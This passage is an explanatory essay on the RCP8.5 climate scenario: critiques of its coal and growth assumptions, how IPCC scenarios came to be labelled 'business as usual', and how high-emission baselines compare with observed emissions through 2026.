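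Their historical evidence is stronger. Worldwide coal use per person was roughly level from the 1920s, at about 18 gigajoules a year, until China's boom raised it to 21. Yet in 98% of the baselines, coal use per person grows for an extended period. Modellers expected similar growth in the 1970s, when a team at IIASA used an early version of MESSAGE to project that liquid fuel from coal would take off around 2000 and reach 10 to 30 million barrels a day by 2030. In 2017, coal supplied far less than 1% of the world's liquid fuel. Even a scenario designed to favour solar power, in an American study from the same period, overestimated recent coal use per person fivefold. Total energy use did grow much as the IIASA team had projected in the lower of its two scenarios.

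Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and should not serve as a benchmark for policy. They added that modelling teams apply Rogner's idea differently. One model, IMAGE, recalculates costs in each period and counts only the learning from fuel already extracted. Extraction is also only part of the cost of energy, which includes transport, taxes and power stations.

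Riahi and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They noted that the unconventional oil and gas and other hard-to-reach fossil fuels burned in RCP8.5 stay within the upper bounds of what the literature considered theoretically extractable. But one of the three surveys they cite for those bounds is Rogner's, so this check is partly circular. Edenhofer, Steckel and colleagues (2018), in *Reports of coal's terminal decline may be exaggerated*, warned against dismissing coal too early. That is fair, but coal use can persist for a long time without growing several times over.

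Van Vuuren's 2019 reply was mostly about forcing and hardly about coal. He agreed that the scenario had become less likely since 2011, because solar and wind power had fallen in price faster than expected and some governments had adopted climate policies. He still thought it worth modelling, since thawing tundra could release methane and lift forcing towards 8.5 watts per square metre even if people emitted less. To give some idea of the size of such effects, Hausfather reports that forcing averaged about 0.25 watts per square metre higher when researchers gave climate models the emissions from RCP8.5 and let the models calculate the carbon dioxide left in the air. The possibility of such effects is a good reason to study a very warm world, but it doesn't make the scenario's assumptions about coal more plausible.

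The criticism of the coal assumption looks sound, but it leaves open what people would burn without climate policy if oil became scarce. The obvious candidates are more oil sands and shale gas, and RCP8.5 already includes a great deal of both. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi estimate its unconventional oil and gas at the equivalent of 180 million barrels a day throughout the century, almost double the world's oil production in 2016.

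### How far "usual" can carry the world

The "usual" part of a century-long baseline is mostly a set of growth rates, and even a modest rate produces a very different world after 75 years. Income per person grows by 1.5% a year in every row of the table above, which makes people three times as rich over 75 years. In the newer scenarios that the IPCC's *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* covers, the world economy grows by 2.7 to 4.1% a year from 2015 to 2050, which would make it two and a half to four times as large.

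RCP8.5 doesn't continue every earlier trend, so its developers had to choose which ones to treat as business as usual. In the scenario, energy use per dollar of output falls at half its historical rate, and coal use per person rises sharply after about ninety years on a plateau.

Economic growth is the trend people question least. In his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky worked out what would happen if it never stopped. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. There are probably fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy, and nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Energy use would hit a limit sooner. If it grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

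Some readers objected that growth need not use more material, since people can value things more without making them bigger. Karnofsky's reply, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that this is possible and says that the argument was never a proof. But the numbers are still strange. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person, and each second of that person's year were worth as much as the world now produces in a year, 2% annual growth would reach that total in 9,150 years. The economy would then have to keep growing for the trend to hold. Karnofsky asks why anyone should expect that of a trend only a couple of hundred years old.

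This argument doesn't directly show whether growth will slow before 2100. Growing at 2% for 75 years would make the economy about 4.4 times as large, which is not physically absurd. But the argument does undermine the idea that steady growth is a neutral default that needs no more justification than the present does. Karnofsky uses "Business As Usual" to describe the view of history people get from a chart beginning in 1950, where growth looks like a steady line. On a chart beginning in 5000 BC, the same decades are a near-vertical spike. Karnofsky thinks growth could stagnate, collapse or, perhaps because of advanced AI, speed up enormously, and the IPCC's range of 2.7 to 4.1% includes none of these outcomes.

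Climate researchers faced a similar problem when they needed pathways to 2300. They could not let emissions in RCP8.5 keep rising for another two centuries, so they adopted a rule that forcing should level off at 12 watts per square metre. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that emissions therefore fall between 2150 and 2250 at a rate similar to this century's cuts in RCP2.6, the pathway with the strictest climate policy, but from a much higher starting point. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi estimate that the extended pathway releases 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon in total, the same amount as in Rogner's entire original supply curve.

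## How did IPCC scenarios come to be called business as usual?

The IPCC named one of its scenarios "Business-as-Usual" in 1990, two decades before RCP8.5 existed. In 2000 it declined to give any scenario that name and explained why. Researchers kept using the phrase, and after 2011 many applied it to RCP8.5, the highest of the four pathways they had.

### Scenario A

For its first assessment, the IPCC asked the United States and the Netherlands to develop emissions scenarios up to 2100. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios from the Response Strategies Working Group* describes the four that resulted. In Scenario A, named "Business-as-Usual", countries rely heavily on coal and become only modestly more efficient. Nobody controls methane and nitrous oxide from farming, and people clear tropical forests until none are left. In Scenario B, countries shift towards natural gas, use energy much more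 efficiently and reverse deforestation. Scenarios C and D add a move to renewable and nuclear energy, after 2050 in C and before 2050 in D.

All four scenarios have the same economic growth and population, which approaches 10.5 billion. They differ in technology and environmental controls, so a reader could subtract the emissions in Scenario D from those in Scenario A to estimate roughly what cleaner technology and stricter controls would achieve, as the analysts in the car country did when they compared 105 million tonnes with 120.

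The label also described policy at the time reasonably well. Few governments had climate policies in 1990, so a no-policy baseline and a current-policies scenario would have looked much the same. Scenario A even included the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer and warm the planet, although it assumed that only some countries would take part. Countries' own projections added up to 10 to 20% more carbon dioxide and methane by 2025 than in Scenario A, so it was not a worst case.

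It is less clear whether anyone expected Scenario A to happen. The document lists the scenario's assumptions but not its likelihood. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) take "business as usual" to mean where the world is heading, and many readers in 1990 probably did too. (Roger Pielke Jr. is a long-standing critic of high-emission scenarios, and Justin Ritchie co-wrote the studies of coal assumptions with Dowlatabadi.) According to Pielke and Ritchie, Scenario A led to a forcing of 10 watts per square metre in 2100, higher than in RCP8.5, and to warming of 2.9 to 6.2°C.

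### IS92a and the appeal of the middle

In 1992 the IPCC published six new scenarios, known as IS92a to IS92f. Their projections of annual carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry in 2100 ranged from 17 billion tonnes to 131 billion. An IPCC review in 1994 advised researchers to run their climate models with the full range.

The IPCC complained in 2000 that studies of climate change and its impacts often used only IS92a and called it the "business-as-usual" scenario. IS92a was an understandable choice, since computing time was scarce and its emissions were middling. But the 1994 review had already warned that a scenario in the middle was not necessarily the most likely, and that there was no objective basis for saying how likely any of the six IS92 scenarios was.

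IS92a was also in the middle in only a few respects, mainly global population, economic growth and carbon dioxide emissions. Some of its regional assumptions were unusual compared with other published scenarios. The six scenarios also left out some kinds of future. In all of them, people in developing countries still earned only 17 to 26% as much as people in industrial countries after a century, up from 6% at the start, so a scenario in the middle of the set is little guide to a world in which poor countries catch up.

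By 1994, the set's sulphur emissions for rich countries were also out of date because they didn't reflect recent laws, including amendments to the US Clean Air Act. Researchers who used IS92a as "business as usual" were therefore leaving out laws that had already passed. This affected projected temperatures as well as air quality, because sulphur pollution cools the planet by reflecting sunlight.

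### A set with no usual case

The IPCC published its next scenarios in 2000 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). Pielke and Ritchie describe an earlier argument over whether to attach likelihoods to the scenarios. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, wanted the IPCC to do so because policy analysts would otherwise have to work out their own. Others thought nobody could assign likelihoods a century ahead, and that trying would mislead users. Their view prevailed, and the writing team concluded that a single business-as-usual scenario was "neither desirable nor possible". The report emphasised four scenarios, so there was no middle one to pick.

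According to a 2012 review by van Vuuren and others that Pielke and Ritchie quote, some environmental groups disliked giving all the scenarios equal standing because readers might conclude that emissions could fall a little without any climate policy. The groups evidently also saw that readers would treat a baseline as a prediction.

Every SRES scenario was a no-policy baseline, because the terms of reference ruled out additional measures designed to limit climate change. Pielke and Ritchie's statement that SRES made no distinction between baselines and policy scenarios is therefore a little misleading, since it had no climate-policy scenarios. The 1994 review had suggested that new scenarios should reflect countries' commitments under the UN climate convention. But, as Hausfather points out, the SRES scenarios left out even the Kyoto Protocol, which governments had negotiated in 1997. The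 two meanings of "business as usual", which had been nearly the same in 1990, were starting to differ.

Modellers at IIASA, which later produced RCP8.5, used a more informative phrase than "business as usual". In *Greenhouse Gas Emissions in a Dynamics-as-Usual Scenario of Economic and Energy Development*, Riahi and Roehrl (2000) applied "dynamics-as-usual" to B2, one of the SRES scenarios, to mean that technology keeps changing at roughly its historical rate over the long run. The phrase makes clear that a rate of change stays the same, while emissions and the energy system may become very different.

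The B2 scenario has no policies to limit carbon. Income per person grows by 2.1% a year until 2050, close to the 2.2% of 1950 to 1990. Carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry rise from 24 billion tonnes in 1990 to 52 billion in 2100. Yet half of the world's energy comes from non-fossil sources by then, up from 18%, and sulphur emissions fall by about a third because countries keep tightening their pollution rules.

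RCP8.5 would not have qualified for this label. Keywan Riahi was the lead author of both the B2 paper and, eleven years later, the RCP8.5 paper. In the later paper, Riahi and colleagues note that energy efficiency improves at about the historical rate in B2 and at half that rate in RCP8.5. B2 was therefore the usual case if "usual" refers to the pace of change.

### Why RCP8.5 became the comparison

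Climate modellers preparing for the IPCC's fifth assessment needed new pathways by 2010, before researchers could finish a full set of social and economic scenarios. According to Hausfather, researchers therefore planned to pick a few forcing pathways from published work so that climate modellers could start at once, while other teams developed new storylines, the SSPs. They expected to combine the two in about 2012, but the SSPs did not appear in final form until 2017, so modellers had to rely on the temporary pathways for years.

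The shortcut suited climate modellers. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), NASA climate modeller Gavin Schmidt explains that they mainly needed a low, a middle and a high pathway, and that the economic story behind each was secondary. A climate model gives the same result whether the carbon dioxide comes from a crowded, poor world or a rich one. A very high pathway is useful even if it is unlikely, because its effects stand out from natural variations in the weather.

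Researchers who studied damage to crops, coasts or health often wanted to compare a world without climate policy to a world with one. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs that came from a model run with no climate policy, so they used it as the no-policy case.

RCP8.5 came to be called business as usual partly by accident, because of which runs the modelling teams supplied. A world without climate policy could plausibly end the century with a radiative forcing of 4.5 or 6 watts per square metre, and some published baselines did. The IPCC recalled in 2022 that researchers had originally described RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5 as low, medium and high cases without strong climate policy. All three forcing levels were possible baselines, but the runs behind RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 reached those levels with the help of climate policy, so only the RCP8.5 run was itself a baseline.

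Pielke blames the IPCC's fifth assessment for recasting the two middle pathways as policy scenarios in *How Climate Change Became Apocalyptic*, and traces the change through the drafts in *Neither Desirable, nor Possible*. In a 2012 draft, virtually all baselines ended above 5 watts per square metre. In the final draft a year later, the majority ended above 6. By publication in 2014, only RCP8.5 fell inside the baseline range.

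The drafts show how RCP8.5 came to be the only pathway treated as a baseline, but the change had begun earlier. The 2011 overview of the pathways already called RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 "stabilisation" scenarios, though it added that RCP6.0 could also serve as a medium baseline. The statement that most baselines lie above 6 W/m² is not a reason to choose 8.5 over 7. RCP8.5 was the only pathway in that range because the set contained nothing between 6 and 8.5.

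Richard Moss and other scenario designers had warned in a 2010 paper, which Hausfather quotes, that RCP8.5 could not be the no-policy reference for the other pathways, because each pathway came from different assumptions about society and technology. Comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5 is like comparing the car country without the tax to a neighbour that has the tax, fewer people and cheaper electric cars. The tax explains only part of why the neighbour's emissions are lower.

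Riahi and colleagues made a fair comparison possible by keeping the socioeconomic assumptions of RCP8.5 and adding enough climate policy to bring forcing down to 6, 4.5 and 2.6 watts per square metre. Those runs would have shown the effect of policy under one set of assumptions, as the four scenarios of 1990 had done. But the lower pathways that climate modellers received came from other teams, which used different assumptions.

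### A phrase in the original paper

The label came from Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5. When comparing their scenario with others in the literature, they wrote that it depicted "a relatively conservative business as usual case", by which they meant low incomes, a large population and slow gains in efficiency. "Conservative" here describes pessimism about technological progress, but a reader who met the phrase elsewhere could easily have taken it to mean a cautious estimate, more likely to be too low than too high.

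Riahi later told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer". He meant that RCP8.5 was one of many business-as-usual scenarios, at the high end of their range. Once that qualification was dropped, RCP8.5 came to be treated as the only business-as-usual scenario.

By 2011, global emissions had risen by 30% in ten years, clean energy was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars, according to Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*. A scenario in which emissions kept climbing must have been easy to mistake for business as usual, even though its use of coal and energy broke with longer trends.

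### What the counts show

Hausfather found that hundreds of papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual" in the years after the fifth assessment. Pielke and Ritchie counted papers that used RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, whether or not they called it "business as usual". They found more than 8,500 on Google Scholar between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021, or about 16 a day. Almost 7,200 used RCP8.5 and nearly 1,500 used SSP5-8.5.

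*How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026) summarises a longer paper by the same pair that also looked at major assessments. RCP8.5 accounted for about a third of all references to the RCPs in the IPCC's fifth assessment, nearly 60% in its special report on the ocean and frozen regions, and more than half in the 2018 US National Climate Assessment. There are four RCPs, so an even share would be a quarter. RCP8.5's share was therefore only slightly above that in the fifth assessment, but more than twice an even share in the later reports.

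These numbers measure how much researchers used the scenario, not how often they misdescribed it. In *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a set of letters in Issues in Science and Technology replying to Pielke and Ritchie in 2021, Schmidt and a NASA colleague compared such counts to judging an article's honesty by how often it contains the word "integrity". The comparison is harsh, but the point is right. For example, the IPCC wanted its sixth assessment to describe a world 4°C warmer, whatever emissions had caused the warming. According to Schmidt, SSP5-8.5 was the only scenario in which enough models produced that much warming. A paper that used it for this purpose would appear in the count, though it made no claim about where the world was heading.

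The way researchers framed their comparisons is more telling. Pielke reports that the 2018 US assessment treated RCP8.5 as the reference and RCP4.5 as the result of successful policy, a comparison that Moss and colleagues had ruled out. Schmidt and the NASA colleague replied that neither that assessment nor recent IPCC reports used the term "business as usual". Both statements can be true, because if a report compares a single future without climate policy to futures with lower emissions, readers will probably take it as the usual case whether or not the phrase appears.

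The same problem makes it hard to accept Pielke and Ritchie's statement that the IPCC labelled RCP8.5 as its single business-as-usual scenario. Their essay uses "baseline", "reference" and "business as usual" interchangeably, and defines a baseline as the most likely future if nobody acts to change it. By that definition, calling RCP8.5 a baseline means calling it likely. Under the IPCC's own glossary for the fifth assessment, a baseline did not have to be the most likely future.

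The SSPs, which succeeded the RCPs, gave modellers alternatives to an 8.5-watt baseline. The SSP baselines ranged from 5 to 8.5 watts per square metre, with the middle storyline ending at about 6.5, and climate modellers also received a no-policy baseline at 7 watts. But the organisers of the new climate runs gave SSP5-8.5 the highest priority, partly so that researchers could compare results with a decade of work on RCP8.5. Some researchers also combined the 8.5 pathway with SSP3, a storyline about a poor and divided world. Pielke says that dozens of studies did this even though the developers of the SSPs had flagged the combination as implausible.

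Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, attribute the misuse to several causes, including the technical complexity of scenarios, the unforeseen effects of the shortcut, and the conflicting needs of modellers and policymakers. They do not allege a conspiracy. Pielke adds that striking results attract journal editors, university press offices and reporters. That seems likely, but the pair's 2021 essay counts papers, not news stories, so it cannot show how much the press contributed.

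Their harshest charge is that the misuse ranks among the worst failures of scientific integrity this century. They compare it to the almost 900 studies published on a supposed breast cancer cell line that really came from a skin cancer. The analogy fits some uses of RCP8.5 better than others. Doctors learn little about breast cancer from experiments on the wrong cells, but a study of how wheat would fare under RCP8.5 can still be correct about that scenario. The error is to drop the condition and report the projected wheat loss as what will happen, or as what climate policy would prevent.

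### The argument in *Nature*

In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the complaint to a wide scientific audience in a *Nature* commentary, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They argued that RCP8.5 began as a high-end case and had become steadily less plausible. Renewable energy had grown quickly, some governments had adopted climate policies, and the International Energy Agency projected much lower emissions. The world seemed to be heading for about 3°C of warming. They asked researchers, communicators and policymakers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, which could lead to poor planning and make cutting emissions seem harder than it was.

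Michael Mann, a climate scientist, replied the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann 2020). He objected that the commentary was an opinion piece and had not been peer reviewed. His more substantial objection was that warming could release more carbon from forests and frozen ground, which simple projections left out. That summer's Australian fires had released roughly twice as much carbon as the country's fossil fuels did in a year. Mann also cited a 2016 study that estimated warming under current policies at 3.2°C, with up to a 17% chance of more than 4.1°C, and he thought even this was too low. He concluded that it was very difficult to rule out more than 4°C of warming under "business-as-usual" climate policies.

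Here Mann uses "business as usual" to mean current policies, which is close to the definition the IPCC later adopted in its sixth assessment. By that definition, the label does not fit RCP8.5, which leaves current policies out. Mann's argument is about how much warming a given amount of emissions might cause. If moderate emissions turned out to produce 4°C, that would be a good reason to worry about moderate emissions, but RCP8.5 would still describe a world with higher emissions.

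The feedbacks would also have to be large to close the gap in forcing, because the middle SSP baseline ends at about 6.5 watts per square metre, 2 watts below RCP8.5. The extra 0.25 watts that Hausfather reported from such feedbacks would close only an eighth of that gap. The models behind that figure represented thawing permafrost poorly, however, so the true figure could be higher. Mann's point is still a good reason not to treat 3°C as a ceiling.

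Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was less concerned about the phrase, writing that dropping it would be fine but "not very substantive". He proposed judging scientific criticisms by how much rewriting they would require, on a scale from changing a sentence or two to completely rewriting every paper.

By that test, the answer depends on the paper. Someone who used RCP8.5 to study how ice sheets respond to strong warming could delete "business as usual" without changing the results. But if a paper subtracts the damage under RCP4.5 from the damage under RCP8.5 and calls the difference the benefit of climate policy, its main result depends on RCP8.5 being a suitable baseline, so changing the label would not be enough. Schmidt concedes part of this in a later essay, where he writes that banks and consultants have used the newer projections as if they were predictions, and that people planning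 for climate change have often assumed that particular pathways are the most likely outcomes.

Schmidt now thinks the phrase made sense when scenarios first explored a world without climate policy, but stopped making sense once governments began to act. This explains why the label was reasonable in 1990, but not why researchers attached it to the highest of many no-policy baselines in 2011.

### The defence of the label

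The clearest defence came in 2021 from Christopher Field, a former co-chair of a working group for the IPCC's fifth assessment, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They were answering Pielke and Ritchie, not the *Nature* commentary. In their letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they wrote that RCP8.5 had long been described as a business-as-usual pathway, with continued emphasis on fossil fuels and no climate policies, and that this "remains 100% accurate" even if other high-emission pathways are more likely. They added that calling a no-policy endpoint "business as usual" was imprecise but not a failure of integrity.

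The two judgments are compatible if "accurate" refers to the description and "imprecise" to the name. RCP8.5 does describe a world with no climate policies and heavy fossil fuel use. The American Meteorological Society's definition of business as usual would cover it too.

But that definition also covers every other no-policy baseline, including the many with much lower emissions. Field and McNutt wrote that until recently it was reasonable to expect a no-policy future of continuing high emissions, "namely RCP8.5". They assumed that such a future meant RCP8.5, which they needed to show. It was reasonable to expect emissions to grow without climate policy, but RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines its developers had reviewed.

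They also argued that warnings about a no-policy world had helped bring about the policies that made RCP8.5 unlikely. Even if the warnings were useful in this way, RCP8.5 may never have been the usual case. Other researchers defended the scenario by arguing that cumulative emissions had stayed close to it, as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) reported, but a match with past emissions would not settle what "business as usual" means either.

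Much of the disagreement comes from the different meanings that people gave to the phrase.

| What "business as usual" means | Where the meaning appears | Does RCP8.5 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| No action aimed at limiting greenhouse emissions | American Meteorological Society; close to Field and McNutt's use | Yes, but so does every other no-policy baseline |
| No policies beyond those in place, and development in line with recent trends | IPCC sixth-assessment glossary | No: it omits existing climate policies and breaks with trends in coal and efficiency |
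| The most likely future if nobody acts to change it | Pielke and Ritchie | No: its developers attached no likelihood to it, and most no-policy baselines were lower |
| Technology changing at its historical rate ("dynamics-as-usual") | Riahi and Roehrl | No: efficiency improves at half the historical rate |

Even the letter writers who rejected Pielke and Ritchie's charge of misconduct gave little support to the label "business as usual". A climate scientist at Columbia University and NASA agreed that researchers should drop the label but keep using RCP8.5 to study what happens as the planet passes successive temperature thresholds. Schmidt and the NASA colleague said business as usual is poorly defined when policy is changing fast, particularly for a general audience.

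### The IPCC's correction

In a box in the third chapter of its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC wrote that high-emission scenarios had become considerably less likely since its fifth assessment but could not be ruled out. Emissions could still be high if, for example, populations or economies grow faster than expected, and strong feedbacks could produce similar warming from lower emissions. The IPCC added that scenarios without additional climate policy typically fall into categories that correspond to roughly 2 to 4°C of warming by 2100, below the usual range for RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5.

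It then says that those two scenarios "do not represent a typical 'business-as-usual' projection" and are useful only as high-end, high-risk cases. The word "typical" leaves room for what the developers had originally meant, an extreme member of a large family of baselines. Peters and van Vuuren were among the chapter's lead authors, and Keywan Riahi, whose 2011 paper had called RCP8.5 a business as usual case, was one of the two scientists who coordinated it. Elsewhere in the chapter, Riahi and colleagues repeat that high-end scenarios are not typical business-as-usual projections and "should therefore not be presented as ...".

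## Have high-emission baselines matched what happened?

Emissions well below a no-policy baseline don't prove that the baseline was wrong. The baseline may have been too high, or climate policy may have reduced emissions, and nobody can measure how much of the gap is due to policy. Epidemiologists have the same problem judging a projection of deaths when people stay at home after hearing it.

Researchers can still test a baseline fairly by checking its assumptions separately. Climate policy mostly changes how much energy people use for each dollar they earn and how much carbon they emit for each unit of energy. It has little effect on population, and over the past twenty years it has probably had little effect on incomes. If a baseline was too high because incomes grew more slowly than modellers expected, policy is probably not the reason. Researchers can also look at the years before most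 climate policies existed, or at countries that have adopted few of them. All of these tests are rough, since a few years of data may mostly reflect a recession, and countries with strict climate policies differ from the rest in many other ways.

### Thirty years of scenarios

The longest comparison is *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020). It compares the IPCC's scenarios of 1990, 1992 and 2000, along with the RCPs and SSPs, against carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1990 and 2018. Detlef van Vuuren is a co-author, so scenario developers were partly assessing their own work. For population, income and energy, the paper compares growth rates because the scenario databases start from different levels.

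Emissions grew by 1.7% a year over the period, close to the medium scenarios in most of the sets. The IPCC's 1990 "Business-as-Usual" scenario, Scenario A, was slightly low. It projected growth of 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020, and actual growth was about 1.8%. After 2000, actual emissions were above all four of the 1990 scenarios. Governments had few climate policies for much of that time, so this is about as fair a test as a no-policy baseline can get, and Scenario A matched carbon dioxide emissions well.

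Whether emissions matched the high scenarios depends heavily on which years researchers look at. From 1999 to 2012 emissions grew fast, close to the high scenarios, and some researchers worried that the top of the range was too low. RCP8.5 came out in 2011, near the end of this period. From 2013 to 2016 growth was below 1% a year, and emissions returned to the middle of the range. Someone who tested the scenarios in 2010 could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who did so in 2018.

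Although the scenarios matched global emissions well, most overestimated emissions growth in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and underestimated it elsewhere. Rich countries adopted much of the early climate policy, so one would expect these errors if the policies worked and the baselines were otherwise sound. But industry also moved abroad, and emissions from making a fridge count in the country with the factory. Pedersen and colleagues calculate that the average EU resident's consumption causes 1.4 tonnes more carbon dioxide a year than the EU's territory emits per person. They could not tell how much of the regional error came from this shift.

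The scenarios also got parts of the energy system wrong. In the 1992 set, non-fossil energy grew by 2.8 to 4.9% a year. It actually grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2017, no faster than fossil energy, and the fossil share stayed at about 82%. The 1992 modellers had therefore expected too much clean energy for those years, whereas critics of high-emission baselines usually complain that modellers expected too little. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can be right for the wrong reasons, and that a good record so far is little proof that it will do as well later.

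### Incomes grew more slowly than expected

Recent baselines look less accurate when their assumptions are checked one by one. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, including Roger Pielke Jr., did this for the four factors of the Kaya identity in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (2020). For every baseline in the databases for the IPCC's fifth assessment and the SSPs, they took each factor's projected growth rate from 2005 to 2020 and subtracted the observed rate from 2005 to 2017.

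Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the fifth-assessment baselines and 73% of the SSP baselines. The apparent conflict with the thirty-year comparison comes mostly from a later starting date and a different set of scenarios. Pedersen and colleagues also found that emissions from 2010 to 2018 followed the low end of the SSP baselines.

The baselines' main error was overestimating growth in income per person. Their population projections were quite accurate, and their projections of energy use per dollar were about right globally. Most of them slightly overestimated carbon per unit of energy. Climate policy could explain the carbon error, but it is unlikely to explain the slow income growth. The financial crisis explains some of the income error. When Burgess and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, that error nearly disappeared in rich countries but hardly changed in most other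 regions.

They then asked how fast incomes would have to grow to catch up. If a baseline's income growth was too high by *E* percentage points a year from 2005 to 2020, the growth needed afterwards is:

*to catch up by 2040: projected growth + (15/20) × E*

*to catch up by 2100: projected growth + (15/80) × E*

Suppose a baseline projected that incomes would grow by 2.5% a year, but they grew by 1.7%, an error of 0.8 percentage points. By 2020, people would be about 11% poorer than in the baseline. Incomes would then have to grow 0.6 points a year faster than the baseline projects to catch up by 2040, but only 0.15 points faster to catch up by 2100.

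Burgess and colleagues doubt that incomes will catch up even by 2100, citing ageing populations, debt, unforeseen crises and the climate damage that baselines leave out. They may be right, but 0.15 percentage points a year is small compared with the uncertainty in growth over eighty years. The error is much better evidence against the baselines' figures for 2040 than against those for 2100.

It also counts more against SSP5-8.5, which assumes very fast income growth, than against RCP8.5, which assumes a poorer world. Twelve years of global averages are a weak test of RCP8.5's coal boom because most of the boom comes later in the century.

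For the years after 2020, Burgess and colleagues compared the baselines with outlooks from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and others. Emissions in those outlooks fall below the entire range of both sets of baselines by 2040, partly because the IEA expects much less coal use. This is a weaker test because it compares one projection with another. The IEA's projection also includes climate policies that governments have adopted, so a no-policy baseline ought to be higher. The comparison can show that the baselines are poor forecasts, but not how much coal people would have burned without the policies.

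### Does RCP8.5 track emissions?

In 2020, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They added up emissions since 2005 and found that the total was within 1% of the scenario's. In an announcement titled *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, the Woodwell Climate Research Center, which the three worked with, described RCP8.5 as the closest match to both past emissions and the expected results of current policies.

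They also projected future emissions, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's summary of the exchange. They combined past emissions with two IEA projections, one for current policies and one for stated policies, and added their own estimates for industry and land use. In both cases, RCP8.5 was the closest RCP for cumulative emissions by 2030, but by 2050 the totals fell between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. They still preferred RCP8.5 for 2050 because the IEA projections left out the extra carbon that warming may release from soils and forests.

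Hausfather and Peters replied that cumulative emissions under the IEA projections were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 in both 2030 and 2050. Both sides used the same energy projections, and the main difference was land use. Schwalm and colleagues assumed that emissions from clearing forests and other changes in land use would rise, whereas these emissions fall in the RCPs and SSPs. Burgess and colleagues point out that the assumed land-use emissions were substantially higher than in any SSP, which offset a mismatch in fossil fuel emissions when the two were added together.

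Land use accounts for only about an eighth of carbon dioxide emissions today, but it could still determine which RCP fits best because the RCPs differ so little in their early decades. The differences are even smaller, in percentage terms, when emissions are added up over time. Suppose a scenario and the real world both start at 30 billion tonnes a year and grow by 2% a year for ten years. Real emissions then stop growing, while the scenario's continue to rise at the same rate. Five years later, annual emissions in the scenario are 10% too high, but the cumulative total is only 2% too high because it includes the ten years in which the two were identical. The total can therefore still look like a close match after annual emissions have diverged.

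Cumulative emissions are the better measure for estimating how much warming to prepare for, because warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. They are less useful for judging where emissions are going, because they respond slowly. A 1% match is also less impressive than it sounds, since revisions to the emissions data can be nearly as large. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains that this year's edition of the Global Carbon Budget raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because researchers now think that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide. That revision is about 0.7% of total emissions.

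Schwalm and colleagues replied that the relevant measure is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which RCP8.5 again matched most closely. That concentration drives warming, but it also depends on how much carbon forests and oceans absorb, so it is a weaker test of whether a scenario includes the right amount of coal. Schwalm and colleagues also said that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when modellers predicted, but newer figures support Hausfather and Peters. According to Carbon Brief, these emissions averaged 4.9 billion tonnes a year from 2016 to 2025, about 21% less than in the previous decade, though they are harder to estimate than fossil emissions.

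Schwalm and colleagues said that nobody can call RCP8.5 misleading, because nobody can check it against future emissions. This is in some tension with their reason for recommending it, which was that it matched past emissions. They also argued that describing the past fifteen years with a lower pathway would assume climate policies that did not exist. That doesn't follow, because emissions can be lower without climate policy if, for example, incomes grow more slowly.

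Their case for the end of the century relied on an estimate, based on economists' expectations of growth, that emissions had a 35% chance of exceeding those in RCP8.5. A newer analysis, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, puts the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5 in 2100 well below 1%. Emissions in 2100 are somewhat higher in SSP5-8.5 than in RCP8.5, but that explains little of the difference between the two estimates.

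The dispute matters less to users who plan only a few decades ahead. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium notes that the projected climate does not differ much between the scenarios until around mid-century. An engineer designing a drain to last twenty years would get similar rainfall figures from any of them. For the same reason, a match up to 2020 is weak evidence for choosing RCP8.5 over the others beyond 2050.

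### Emissions up to 2026

Since that exchange, annual emissions have moved further from the high pathways. The Global Carbon Budget reports that total carbon dioxide emissions, including land use, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. If the faster growth had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 49 billion tonnes instead of 42.8 billion.

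Total emissions will still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. The whole increase comes from land use, mainly peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia during a strong El Niño, the Pacific warming that brings drought to the region. The small fall in fossil emissions is uncertain, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Coal emissions are up by 0.6%, which is far slower growth than in RCP8.5, though some people had hoped for a collapse.

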